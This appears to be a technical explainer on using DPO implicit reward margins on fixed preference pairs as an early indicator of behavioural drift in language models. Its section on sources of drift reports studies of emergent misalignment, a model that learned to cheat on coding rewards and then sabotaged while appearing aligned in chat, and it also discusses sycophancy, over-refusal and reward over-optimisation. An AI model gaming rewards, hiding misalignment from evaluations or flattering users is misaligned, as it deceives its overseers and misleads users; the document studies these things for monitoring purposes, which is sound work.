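# Detecting behavioural drift in language models from preference-training signals

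## Preference fine-tuning and behavioural drift

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, or piece of text, given the text so far. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x, written π(y | x), is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A model trained only on web text continues documents well but follows instructions badly, so developers train it further, first on demonstrations of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then on judgements about which of two answers is better (preference fine-tuning). Preference fine-tuning shapes much of what users recognise as a chatbot's manner, such as how readily it refuses, how long its answers are and how often it agrees with them. It can also cause behavioural drift, which is an unintended change in how a model tends to act, measured between two versions under the same conditions.

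Preference fine-tuning also produces numbers as a by-product, most importantly a running measure of how strongly the model favours preferred answers over rejected ones. These numbers take almost no extra work to collect and would be very useful if they could be used to detect drift early, which depends a good deal on where they come from.

### From comparisons to a reward

Preference fine-tuning uses preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two answers, one labelled preferred and the other rejected. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI collected such pairs for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The contractors agreed on only about 73% of comparisons, so the labels are noisy.

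To turn comparisons into scores, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests that also serves to rate sports teams. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score, its reward r(x, y), and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

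Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. An answer has a 50% chance of being preferred if the two rewards are equal, 73% if its reward is higher by one, and 95% if it is higher by three. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons determine the gaps between the rewards for answers to a prompt, but not their absolute level.

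A reward model is a network that estimates these hidden scores. Developers usually take a copy of the language model and replace its output layer with one that yields a single number. They then train it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the preferred answer and y_l is the rejected one. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on some labellers' choices and tested them on other labellers' choices. The models predicted the new labellers' choices about 70% of the time, slightly less often than labellers agree with each other.

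### The pull towards the reference model

The developer then tunes the language model by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make higher-scoring answers more likely. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimisation (PPO). *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists successors such as GRPO that drop one of PPO's auxiliary networks to save memory.

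Without a brake this goes wrong. A reward model is accurate only on text resembling what it learned from, and hard optimisation tends to find the text on which it errs. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes the outcome as nonsensical text that exploits flaws in the reward model. The usual brake is a penalty for moving away from a reference model, a frozen copy of the model as it stood before this stage. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

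$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

In words: let the tuned model write answers, take for each one the logarithm of how many times more probable it is under the tuned model than under the reference model, and average. The result is zero when the two models agree exactly and positive otherwise. The whole objective is then

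$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where β sets the price of departure. The penalty restrains the average departure over the training prompts and is indifferent to its direction. A model can stay close to its reference on average and still behave quite differently on a rare kind of prompt, so a small KL divergence is no guarantee against drift.

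### Direct Preference Optimization

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that skips both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. DPO starts from the objective above and solves exactly for the model that maximises it.

With the KL term written out, the quantity to maximise for one prompt is the average of r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)). Changing the sign, dividing by β and moving the reward inside the logarithm turns this into minimising the average of

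$$\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}$$

The denominator is not a probability distribution, because over all answers it does not sum to one. Dividing it by its own sum, Z(x), makes it one. The expression then becomes a KL divergence between π and this new distribution, minus log Z(x), which no choice of π can alter. A KL divergence reaches zero only when its two distributions coincide, so the best model is

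$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Preference fine-tuning often trains a model to maximise reward minus β times its KL divergence from a reference model. The optimal model is the reference model with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. Suppose the reference model allows only two answers, equally probable, with rewards of 1 and 0. The optimal model gives the better answer 73% of the time at β = 1 and more than 99.99% of the time at β = 0.1.

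The formula is useless for direct calculation, since Z(x) is a sum over every answer the model could possibly write. But it also runs backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term depends on the prompt alone, and the two answers in a preference pair share a prompt. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference of their rewards, so β log Z(x) cancels. What is left expresses the probability of a human choice in terms of two language models, and fitting it to the recorded choices gives the DPO loss, with π_θ the model in training:

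$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here r̂(y) is the implicit reward of an answer y. It equals β times the difference between the answer's log-probability under π_θ and its log-probability under π_ref. The difference r̂(y_w) − r̂(y_l) is the implicit reward margin. Training is meant to widen this margin, and it gives the most weight to pairs that the implicit reward currently ranks in the wrong order.

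DPO takes less compute than the classic pipeline. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that it keeps two models in memory instead of four and learns from a fixed dataset instead of generating new answers throughout training. They also report that DPO copes less well with noisy labels and with prompts unlike its training data. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes DPO as a standard alternative for open-weight models, those whose weights anyone can download.

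The margin is convenient for monitoring because the DPO loss is a function of it, so a DPO run already computes it. The same formula works for any tuned model and reference model that assign probabilities to the same text, whether or not the tuned model was trained with DPO. One can therefore always calculate the reward for which the tuned model would have been the optimum, but this algebraic fact does not by itself show that the reward reflects what people prefer. The link to people's preferences holds at the exact optimum, which a finite run on a finite set of pairs does not reach. The loss also constrains differences between answers in a dataset, whereas users see answers that the model writes itself.

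### What counts as drift

Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, offer a usable definition. Choose a behaviour and a measure B of it, and fix a threshold ε. A behavioural shift has occurred between consecutive versions if

$$|B(M_t) - B(M_{t-1})| > \varepsilon$$

In an invented example, a medical assistant should tell people with urgent symptoms to get help at once. Three successive versions do so 85%, 90% and 20% of the time. With a threshold of ten percentage points, the rise to 90% does not count as a behavioural change, but the fall to 20% does. The definition of behavioural change includes welcome and deliberate changes, while drift refers only to unintended ones.

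The choice of drift measure matters because average accuracy can hide most of the changes in individual answers. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of requests for which the type of outcome (answer, abstain, escalate, authorise an action) differs between two versions, and cautions that a nonzero value is not in itself a failure. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) tracked a similar mismatch rate alongside accuracy for the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On one arithmetic task, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose by about 18 percentage points while 77% of its final answers changed.

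The threshold must also exceed the measurement noise. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, gives the hypothetical example of a misalignment rate rising from 0.4% to 0.9%. This could happen without any change in the model, because models answer differently each time and the AI judges that grade them make mistakes. Kaplan proposes a null test, which compares two samples from the same unchanged model and should show no difference. Kaplan considers the nearest published equivalent to be a check by Chen and colleagues, in which repeated answers from unchanged versions differed 2.8% and 7.0% of the time.

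### Where drift comes from

Further fine-tuning is the best-studied source of behavioural drift. Betley and colleagues, whose work Kaplan reviews, trained a model to write insecure code and found that it gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as asserting that AI should enslave humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Qi and colleagues found that even benign training data can weaken a model's safety training. Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful from none to all. Harmful advice shifted the models towards self-interested behaviour and compliance with harmful requests far more than correct advice did. The change was concentrated in particular behaviours, so a single overall score would have missed it.

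A new reward signal can have the same effect even when the data contains no harmful text. In a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues that Kaplan also describes, a model that learned to cheat on coding rewards became misaligned on six evaluations, including sabotage. After safety training on chat prompts, the model appeared aligned in chat evaluations but remained misaligned in agentic tasks. A later section covers public cases of drift from reward signals in ChatGPT.

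Users of a commercial model face a third source of drift, because the provider can change the model without changing its name. According to *Silent Updates* (2026), Google documents one model name as always pointing to the latest stable version. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) compares tests of ChatGPT-5 under the same API name in August and October 2025, using 14 conversation openers about conspiracies, delusions and pseudo-science. In August the model showed roughly ten times as many negative behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, as positive ones. In October it showed about ten times as many positive behaviours as negative ones. The sample is small, and the August figures came from an earlier benchmark. But a change in the grading is unlikely to explain the reversal, because ChatGPT-4o's results barely changed between the same two dates.

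A large drop in a score does not by itself show that a model has lost an ability. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023. Half the test numbers were prime, but the June version called nearly every number composite. Its replies averaged 4 characters, down from 638 in March, because it had stopped working through the steps that the prompt asked for. This looks to me more like a change in how the model responds than a loss of ability.

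A host can compress a model without further training by storing its weights at lower precision (quantisation), which makes the model cheaper to serve. Only one of the seven hosts that *Silent Updates* examined disclosed doing so. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) compared 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models with Meta's released weights and found that 11 deviated. Each audit cost less than a dollar. *Token Arena* (2026) compares an endpoint's token probabilities on 1,024 fixed prompts with those of the developer's own service. Such checks are good at detecting changes, but they don't show whether a change matters.

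### What an early indicator has to do

Measuring behaviour directly is slow. To test ChatGPT in its ordinary chat interface, separately from the API, Kirgis and colleagues had research assistants paste messages by hand through 20-turn conversations and grade every reply. The study's two human graders agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.41 between their scores for individual behaviours. AI judges are faster, but someone still has to choose the behaviours, generate the answers and pick the settings, and the settings can change the result. For example, Kaplan trained a model that reasons before it answers on data that was up to three-quarters harmful, and its answers were indistinguishable from those of a model trained on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, the same weights drifted steadily more as the harmful share increased.

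Scoring a fixed preference pair avoids most of this work. The text already exists, so the model only has to assign it probabilities, and a developer can repeat the calculation on every saved version during training. That makes the margin an obvious candidate for a proxy, a cheap quantity watched in place of the behaviour of interest. To be worth watching as an early warning, a proxy has to meet three demands:

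1. It responds to the behaviour: when the behaviour shifts, the proxy moves, and it moves further for a larger shift.
2. It stays still when only other things change, such as the length of answers, their wording, or the luck of sampling.
3. It moves before the behaviour becomes visible to users or costly to deal with.

Ciaperoni and colleagues set similar requirements for explanations of a shift, which should be relevant to the behaviour, include placebo controls and provide a way to locate the onset. Kaplan's design shows how one might check response and stillness in practice. Its graded doses of harmful advice test whether a reading changes with the behaviour, while its null test and training on correct advice test whether the reading stays steady when the behaviour does not change. An endpoint check like *Token Arena*'s would do badly on stillness if used as a behavioural alarm, because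 any change in the probabilities can set it off.

Early warning is harder to achieve. Nghiem and colleagues built a monitor that reads a model's internal activations, and by Kaplan's account it separates harmful from harmless fine-tuning almost perfectly. However, it detects significant drift at about the point in training when the answers become measurably misaligned. Such a monitor may save money without giving earlier warning of misalignment.

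A proxy should move early when behaviour is drifting and stay still when it is not, but these requirements can conflict. If a proxy moves while the behaviour looks unchanged, only a later or better measurement of the behaviour can distinguish an early warning from a false alarm. In Kaplan's reasoning model, the internal readings rose with the harmful share while the answers did not change. The rise would have been mistaken for noise if nobody had tested the model with its reasoning switched off.

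## How an implicit reward margin is computed on fixed test pairs

Computing an implicit reward margin requires the tuned model, its reference model and a set of preference pairs. These should be test pairs that are kept out of training and are identical for every version of the model. DPO training directly raises the margin on the training pairs, so a rise there is weak evidence of anything else.

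### From two answers to one number

The developer runs the prompt and the preferred answer through the tuned model and records the probability of each token in the answer, given the text before it. The logarithms of these probabilities add up to the log-probability of the whole answer. The developer then does the same for the rejected answer, and for both answers under the reference model, which gives four log-probabilities per pair.

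Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −50 and the rejected one −52, while the tuned model gives them −48 and −60. With β = 0.1:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{reward of the preferred answer} &= 0.1 \times (-48 + 50) = 0.2\\
\text{reward of the rejected answer} &= 0.1 \times (-60 + 52) = -0.8\\
\text{margin} &= 0.2 - (-0.8) = 1.0
\end{aligned}
$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a margin of 1.0 implies a probability of σ(1.0) ≈ 0.73 that a hypothetical judge whose preferences match the implicit reward would pick the preferred answer. The tuned model's probability of generating that exact answer is a separate quantity, e^(−48), which is practically zero.

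The last step is to average the margins over all the test pairs. A single margin can also be broken down by token, since *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) shows that the implicit reward of an answer is a sum of log-ratios, one for each token. In the example, the rejected answer's log-probability fell by 8. That fall could be spread over the whole text or come almost entirely from an opening "Sure", and these would be quite different findings about the model's behaviour.

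Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, scored fixed pairs in this way after each stage of a two-stage training run. They note that the evaluation is deterministic because the model generates no text. The scores therefore have no random variation from sampling answers, but they still depend on which pairs happened to be in the test set.

Preparation errors can distort the margin. Fireworks AI, a model-hosting company, warns that both answers in a pair need an identical prompt prefix, because mismatched formatting corrupts the signal. The reference model's log-probabilities can be stored and reused, but Fireworks advises tying them to a particular base model and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation of a widely used open-source training tool, gives a default limit of 1,024 tokens for prompt and answer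 together, and the tool cuts off any text past the limit. Two long answers that differ only after the cut-off would get a margin of exactly zero.

### Comparing two versions

Drift is a change between versions, so the quantity to watch is the change in the margin. Let M_A and M_B be the margins of two versions of a model, A and B, on the same pair, with the same β and the same reference model. Both margins contain the same two reference log-probabilities, which cancel in the subtraction:

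$$M_B - M_A = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_B(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_A(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_B(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_A(y_l \mid x)}\right]$$

Suppose further training moves the model in the example from −48 and −60 to −51 and −66. The rewards are now −0.1 and −1.4, and the margin is 1.3. The increase of 0.3 also follows without the reference model: the preferred answer lost 3 and the rejected answer lost 6, and 0.1 × (−3 + 6) = 0.3. (The margin grew while the preferred answer became less likely, a pattern that a later section takes up.)

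The level and sign of the margin both depend on the reference model. If the reference log-probabilities had been −50 and −66, the two versions would have had margins of −0.4 and −0.1. The change would still be 0.3, but the pair would count as wrongly ranked in both versions.

The cancellation fails if the reference model changes between measurements, which can easily happen. In Bhandari and colleagues' training runs, each stage used the model at the start of that stage as its reference, so the training margin restarted from zero at the second stage. For evaluation, they always used the original base model as the reference. Hugging Face's tool also has an option, off by default, that blends the tuned model into the reference model every 512 steps.

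β needs the same care because the margin is proportional to it. The raw difference of 10 in the worked example gives a margin of 1.0 at β = 0.1, 3.0 at β = 0.3 and 5.0 at β = 0.5. All three settings occur in practice. In the original DPO experiments, Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation, while Bhandari and colleagues used 0.3. Dividing each margin by its β puts them all back into units of log-probability. The models may still differ after this correction, because β affects the training itself. A run at β = 0.1 has to move the raw difference five times as far as a run at β = 0.5 to reach the same loss on a pair.

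β makes no difference to which of two answers gets the higher implicit reward. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, leaves it out when scoring fixed answers with a DPO-tuned model and its reference. On one of the benchmark's measures, a DPO-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B averaged 55.4, against 70.0 for a dedicated reward model of similar size. A high implicit reward is thus a fairly weak sign that an answer is good, even where the arithmetic is right.

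Margins on different test sets are not comparable either, even at the same β. Bhandari and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on harmlessness preferences from two public datasets. The margin on held-out pairs reached 0.925 for HH-RLHF and 14.071 for PKU-SafeRLHF. They attribute the gap to a much stronger harmlessness signal in PKU-SafeRLHF, so the gap does not show that the model trained on that dataset became fifteen times as harmless.

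### What a training dashboard logs

A DPO run usually logs five related quantities. Here they are for the worked example, treated as a test set with one pair:

| Quantity | Definition | Before training | Worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen reward | Average implicit reward of preferred answers | 0 | 0.2 |
| Rejected reward | Average implicit reward of rejected answers | 0 | −0.8 |
| Margin | Chosen reward minus rejected reward | 0 | 1.0 |
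| Reward accuracy | Share of pairs with a margin above zero | 50% if ties count as half | 100% |
| Loss | Average of −log σ(margin) | 0.69 | 0.31 |

The implicit reward margin also goes by other names. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025), for instance, uses "implicit reward gap". Reward accuracy is also easy to confuse with ranking accuracy, which does not use the reference model and measures only how often the tuned model gives the preferred answer the higher probability.

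The average margin, the accuracy and the loss all summarise the same per-pair margins, but they can disagree. If two pairs have margins of 10 and −1, the average margin of 4.5 looks good, but the accuracy is 50% and the loss is 0.66, barely better than before training. Bhandari and colleagues found such a disagreement when they trained a model on helpfulness and then on harmlessness, using PKU-SafeRLHF. During the second stage, the average margin on helpfulness pairs roughly doubled, from 0.622 to 1.230, while reward accuracy on those pairs fell from 67.3% to 57.4%. They treat the fall in accuracy as the clearer evidence that helpfulness had suffered. A minority of pairs with very large margins could produce such a result, so the whole distribution is worth plotting.

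The chosen and rejected rewards are worth logging separately because a change in either one can move the margin. A negative chosen reward means the tuned model gives the preferred answer less probability than the reference model does. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) compares 16 DPO configurations and finds that a positive chosen reward is more informative than the margin or the accuracy for deciding which saved version to keep.

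Tools can also miscalculate the margin. Thinking Machines' *DPO guide*, which documents a commercial fine-tuning service, prints a sample log with a chosen reward of 0.0536, a rejected reward of 0.0322 and a margin of 0.0021. The guide defines the margin as the difference between the rewards, which is 0.0215, ten times the logged value. Its example run uses β = 0.1, so the code that produced the log probably multiplied by β twice. The logged loss of 0.684 supports this. Because the loss curve bends upwards, the average loss cannot be lower than the loss at the average margin. That minimum is 0.692 for an average margin of 0.0021, which is above the logged loss, and 0.682 for a margin of 0.0215.

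von Csefalvay (2025), in *The post-training instrument cluster*, a practitioner's guide to these dashboards, invites the same slip by describing the preference probability as the sigmoid of the margin "scaled by beta", although β is already in the margin. The guide treats a growing margin as a sign of learning, and chosen and rejected rewards that approach each other as possible forgetting. Those are sensible readings of training progress, but numbers logged during training come from whichever pairs the latest batches contain. Hugging Face's tool leaves evaluation on held-out pairs switched off by default. A developer who wants to watch for drift has to switch it on and supply the test pairs, which the tool accepts as several named sets.

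### Margins without a reference model

The simplest variant is the log-probability margin, log π(y_w | x) − log π(y_l | x). In the worked example it is 12 for the tuned model and 2 for the reference model. Some implementations compute the implicit reward margin from these two values. PyTorch's *Source code for torchtune.rlhf.loss.dpo*, for example, subtracts the reference model's margin from the tuned model's and multiplies the result by β, which again gives 1.0.

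The reference model cancels out when two versions are compared, so the change in the implicit reward margin is β times the change in the log-probability margin. Measuring only the change therefore doesn't require the reference model. A log-probability margin of zero means the model is equally likely to write either answer, while an implicit reward margin of zero means tuning has not changed how much the model favours one answer over the other.

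SimPO, a training method that Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, proposed as a simpler alternative to DPO, also does without a reference model. Its reward is the average log-probability per token, multiplied by β:

$$r_{\mathrm{SimPO}}(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where |y| is the number of tokens in the answer. Part of the motivation was a mismatch between DPO's reward and the way models generate text. After DPO training, only about half of the training pairs had a preferred answer with the higher average log-probability. Dividing by length also counters the tendency of longer answers to have lower total log-probabilities, an effect that a later section covers.

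The choice of margin can change the result for a pair. If both answers in the worked example have 40 tokens, the tuned model's average log-probabilities are −1.2 and −1.5 per token, and the SimPO margin at β = 2 is 0.6. If the rejected answer has 50 tokens instead, both averages are −1.2 and the SimPO margin is zero, although the implicit reward margin is still 1.0.

SimPO's numbers are on a different scale from DPO's. Meng and colleagues recommend a β between 2.0 and 2.5. Their loss also subtracts a target margin, usually between 0.5 and 1.5, before applying the logistic function, so that training widens the preferred answer's lead to at least that target. A SimPO loss of 0.69 on a pair therefore means that its margin equals the target, whereas the same loss in DPO means that the margin has not changed since the start of training.

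### Pairs that target one behaviour

A large set of general preference pairs mixes many behaviours, and shifts in them can offset each other. After Bhandari and colleagues' first training stage on HH-RLHF, which trained on harmlessness alone, the margin was +0.925 on harmlessness pairs and −0.508 on helpfulness pairs, where reward accuracy had fallen to 38.1%. A test set with equal parts of each would have given an average of about +0.21, hiding the negative margin on helpfulness. Shifts in rare behaviours are even easier to miss. If 5% of the pairs concern refusals, a fall of 2.0 in their margin lowers the overall average by only 0.1.

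Separate sets avoid this problem. Within each pair, the prompt should be the same and the two answers should differ in one behaviour and as little else as possible. For refusal, *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) describes a simple way to get 10,000 contrasting pairs, which is to combine 100 ordinary instructions with 100 typical openings of refusing and complying answers, such as "Sorry I can't" and "Sure! Let me". The pairs were made for steering a model's internal activations, but the same texts would work for margins. It helps to treat the refusal as the preferred answer throughout and to keep harmful and harmless prompts apart. A rising margin on harmful prompts is then usually welcome, while a rise on harmless ones points to over-refusal.

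The probability of a single stock phrase is only a partial measure of refusal. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) uses the log-probability of "I can't" to measure how likely a small Llama model is to refuse. The phrase accounted for about 88% of the refusals in a set of 11,000 prompts. Yet when a refused prompt was compared with an answered one, the refused prompt had the higher score only about 76% of the time, against 50% by chance. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) instead adds up the probabilities of a list of refusal phrases. This should be more robust if tuning changes only the wording the model uses most often, provided that no phrase on the list is the beginning of another.

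Test pairs for sycophancy, or undue agreement with the user, contrast an answer that agrees with the user with one that corrects them. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes giving in on a verifiably false claim from adopting a user's opinion after first staying neutral, and builds 3,000 conversations for each. In every conversation, the assistant takes a position, the user pushes back, and the next answer either gives way or holds firm. These two endings can serve as a test pair. The two kinds of sycophancy belong in separate sets because a model could hold firm on facts and still echo the user's opinions.

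The choice of comparison answer also affects which changes the margin can detect. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) pairs sycophantic answers with neutral ones. A margin computed on such pairs could stay level while the model became less willing to correct people, because neither answer contains a correction.

Multiple-choice questions make the answers even shorter. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) states a user's philosophical opinion and offers two options. The margin is the log-probability of the option that agrees with the user minus that of the other. One of the paper's two models, Gemma 2 27B, had a 93% bias towards option A, so each of the 300 questions appears with its options in both orders. If the bias adds a fixed amount to option A's log-probability, it raises the margin when the agreeing option is A and lowers it by the same amount when the agreeing option is B, so averaging the two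 margins cancels the bias.

Even when a test set is carefully labelled, its margin may reflect something other than the labelled property. When Bhandari and colleagues trained a model only on instruction-following pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset, its margin on honesty pairs rose to 7.471, compared with 5.331 after training on the honesty pairs themselves. They conclude that the two objectives are compatible. But the preferred answers in both sets may be better written, in which case the honesty margin partly measures general quality. One way to check is to add control pairs whose answers differ in quality but are equally honest, and see whether the margin on those pairs rises too.

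## Whether the margin follows what the model writes

The margin on test pairs and the text users see both come from the same model probabilities, so they are related. But a model can get better at ranking answers it is given without getting better at writing its own.

### Ranking two answers and writing one

A model spreads its probability over every answer it could give, and a test pair covers only two of them. If the rest of the probability moves, the model's behaviour changes, but the margin may stay the same. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, describe a model that gets better at ranking a dataset's answers while shifting probability to bad answers that the dataset doesn't contain. Its DPO loss improves, but its win rate (the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers its answers) falls.

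In an invented example, a prompt has three possible answers, and the judge always prefers A to B and B to C. The test pair compares A with B, and C appears in no pair. In the table, β = 0.1, each version is compared with the reference model, and a tie counts as half a win.

| | Reference model | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A (good) | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Probability of B (mediocre) | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
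| Probability of C (bad) | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| Implicit reward margin, A over B | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| DPO loss on the pair | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| A more probable than B? | No | Yes | No |
| Win rate against the reference model | 50% | 38% | 58% |

Version 1 now writes the worst answer 60% of the time, although a training dashboard would show a higher margin, a lower loss and a correctly ranked pair. The preferred answer has also become slightly more probable, so the problem is not likelihood displacement, which a later section covers. Version 2's answers have improved noticeably, but its margin is still exactly zero because the probabilities of A and B rose by the same factor. A flat margin therefore doesn't prove that behaviour has stayed the same.

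Zhang and Ranganath generalize this argument by setting two conditions for a score that evaluates a text-writing model on preferences alone. The score should be higher when the judge is more likely to prefer the model's answer, and it should weight each answer by how often the model writes it. They prove that only win rate, and variants of it that stretch or compress the preference probabilities, meet both conditions. Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs fails the second condition because the model might almost never write the answers in those pairs.

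Computing the DPO loss on fresh answers from the model would fix the weighting, but Zhang and Ranganath show that a lower loss still wouldn't guarantee a higher win rate. The loss measures how well the model's implicit reward predicts the judge's choices, and a model can get better at predicting those choices without writing answers the judge likes more. Zhang and Ranganath recommend choosing between saved versions of the model by a metric other than the loss, and point to earlier work that used win rate directly.

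Win rate can also miss drift, because it measures whether a judge likes the answers, and a judge who likes agreement will reward a model for becoming more sycophantic. The experiments below mostly use win rate to measure behaviour, so they test whether margins follow overall quality. There is less evidence on whether margins follow one particular habit.

### How well preference-tuned models rank

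Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, checked whether tuned models assign higher probability to preferred answers than to rejected ones. They scored open models such as Llama 2 7B Chat, Gemma 7B IT and Zephyr 7B DPO on samples of 1,000 examples from common preference datasets. Most of the models had a ranking accuracy below 60%. On one dataset, AlpacaFarm, four tuned models scored 40–42%, which is worse than guessing. This is partly because preferred answers tend to be longer, and every additional token lowers the total probability. The same models reached 53–54% when probabilities were averaged per token.

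Perhaps no model could do better, given that people disagree and that training holds the model near its reference. To find out, Chen, Malladi and colleagues derived the ranking that perfect training would produce. If a share α of raters prefer y_w to y_l, the ideal model π* satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

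With 80% agreement and β = 0.1, the last factor is 4 to the power of 10, or about a million. The ideal model would rank such a pair correctly unless the reference model favoured the wrong answer by more than a million to one. Over a range of β values, the four models' median ideal accuracies were 93% to 99%, or 73% to 98% with per-token averages. Their real accuracies were 19 to 59 percentage points below these medians.

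The cause seems to be the reference model's starting position. Suppose the reference model gives the rejected answer a log-probability c higher than the preferred one. The tuned model ranks the pair correctly only once its implicit reward margin exceeds βc. With β = 0.1 and c = 10, the margin must exceed 1, which means a loss below 0.31 on the pair. With c = 50, the margin must exceed 5 and the loss must fall below 0.007. Few pairs get that far in an ordinary training run. When Chen, Malladi and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on the HH-RLHF dataset, fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked training pairs had become correctly ranked by the point of lowest validation loss. The margin grew mainly on pairs that the model already ranked correctly.

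On a dashboard, the average margin and reward accuracy can both rise steadily through a whole run while the model barely changes which answer it ranks as likelier. Chen, Malladi and colleagues consider ranking accuracy more practically important than reward accuracy, because users receive text from the tuned model and not from its ratio to the reference model, though they don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality either.

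### Close to the reference model and far from it

Low ranking accuracy would not matter for monitoring if it still changed along with the model's answers. Chen, Malladi and colleagues tested this in two ways, again with Pythia 2.8B. First, they took saved versions of the model from a single pass of DPO training and measured ranking accuracy and win rate, which GPT-4 judged on 500 responses to training prompts. They plotted both measures against how far the model's weights had moved from their starting values. Second, they varied the reference model's influence in the DPO loss, trained a model at each of nine settings from zero to double the normal influence, and compared the best version from each.

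In both experiments, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while the model was close to its reference, but as it moved further away, win rate fell even though ranking accuracy kept rising. The loss on held-out pairs was still falling when the win rate began to fall, so this was not ordinary overfitting. Chen, Malladi and colleagues speculate that increasing the margin too much damages the writing ability a model acquired in pretraining.

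If the pattern holds generally, a metric computed on fixed pairs is more useful early in training than late, and developers should log the distance from the reference model alongside it. However, the evidence comes from one small model and one dataset, and the prompts came from the training data. Developers would have to locate the turning point again for each new setup by measuring the model's behaviour directly, which the proxy was meant to make unnecessary.

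### When the reward rises and the answers get worse

The late phase of those runs is an example of over-optimisation, in which the quantity being optimised keeps improving while independent judges rate the answers lower. That quantity is the reward model's score in the classic pipeline and the margin on the training pairs in DPO. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied the problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues studied it for DPO and similar methods in 2024 and, according to Zhang and Ranganath, found that reward accuracy and ranking accuracy correlate little with win rate.

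Meng and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall in the quality of generated text as they raised SimPO's target margin, the minimum lead for preferred answers over rejected ones. A developer who took larger margins as a sign of better behaviour would have kept raising the target even after quality began to fall.

Comparisons between methods give more support to the idea that the margin follows what the model writes. Meng and colleagues report that SimPO ranks held-out pairs more accurately than DPO does, and they attribute its better answers to this. With Mistral 7B as the base model, SimPO won 21.5% of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo and DPO won 15.1%, after a correction for answer length. Ranking and writing can evidently improve together when both methods are sensibly tuned, but they stop doing so when someone applies a method beyond the point where it helps.

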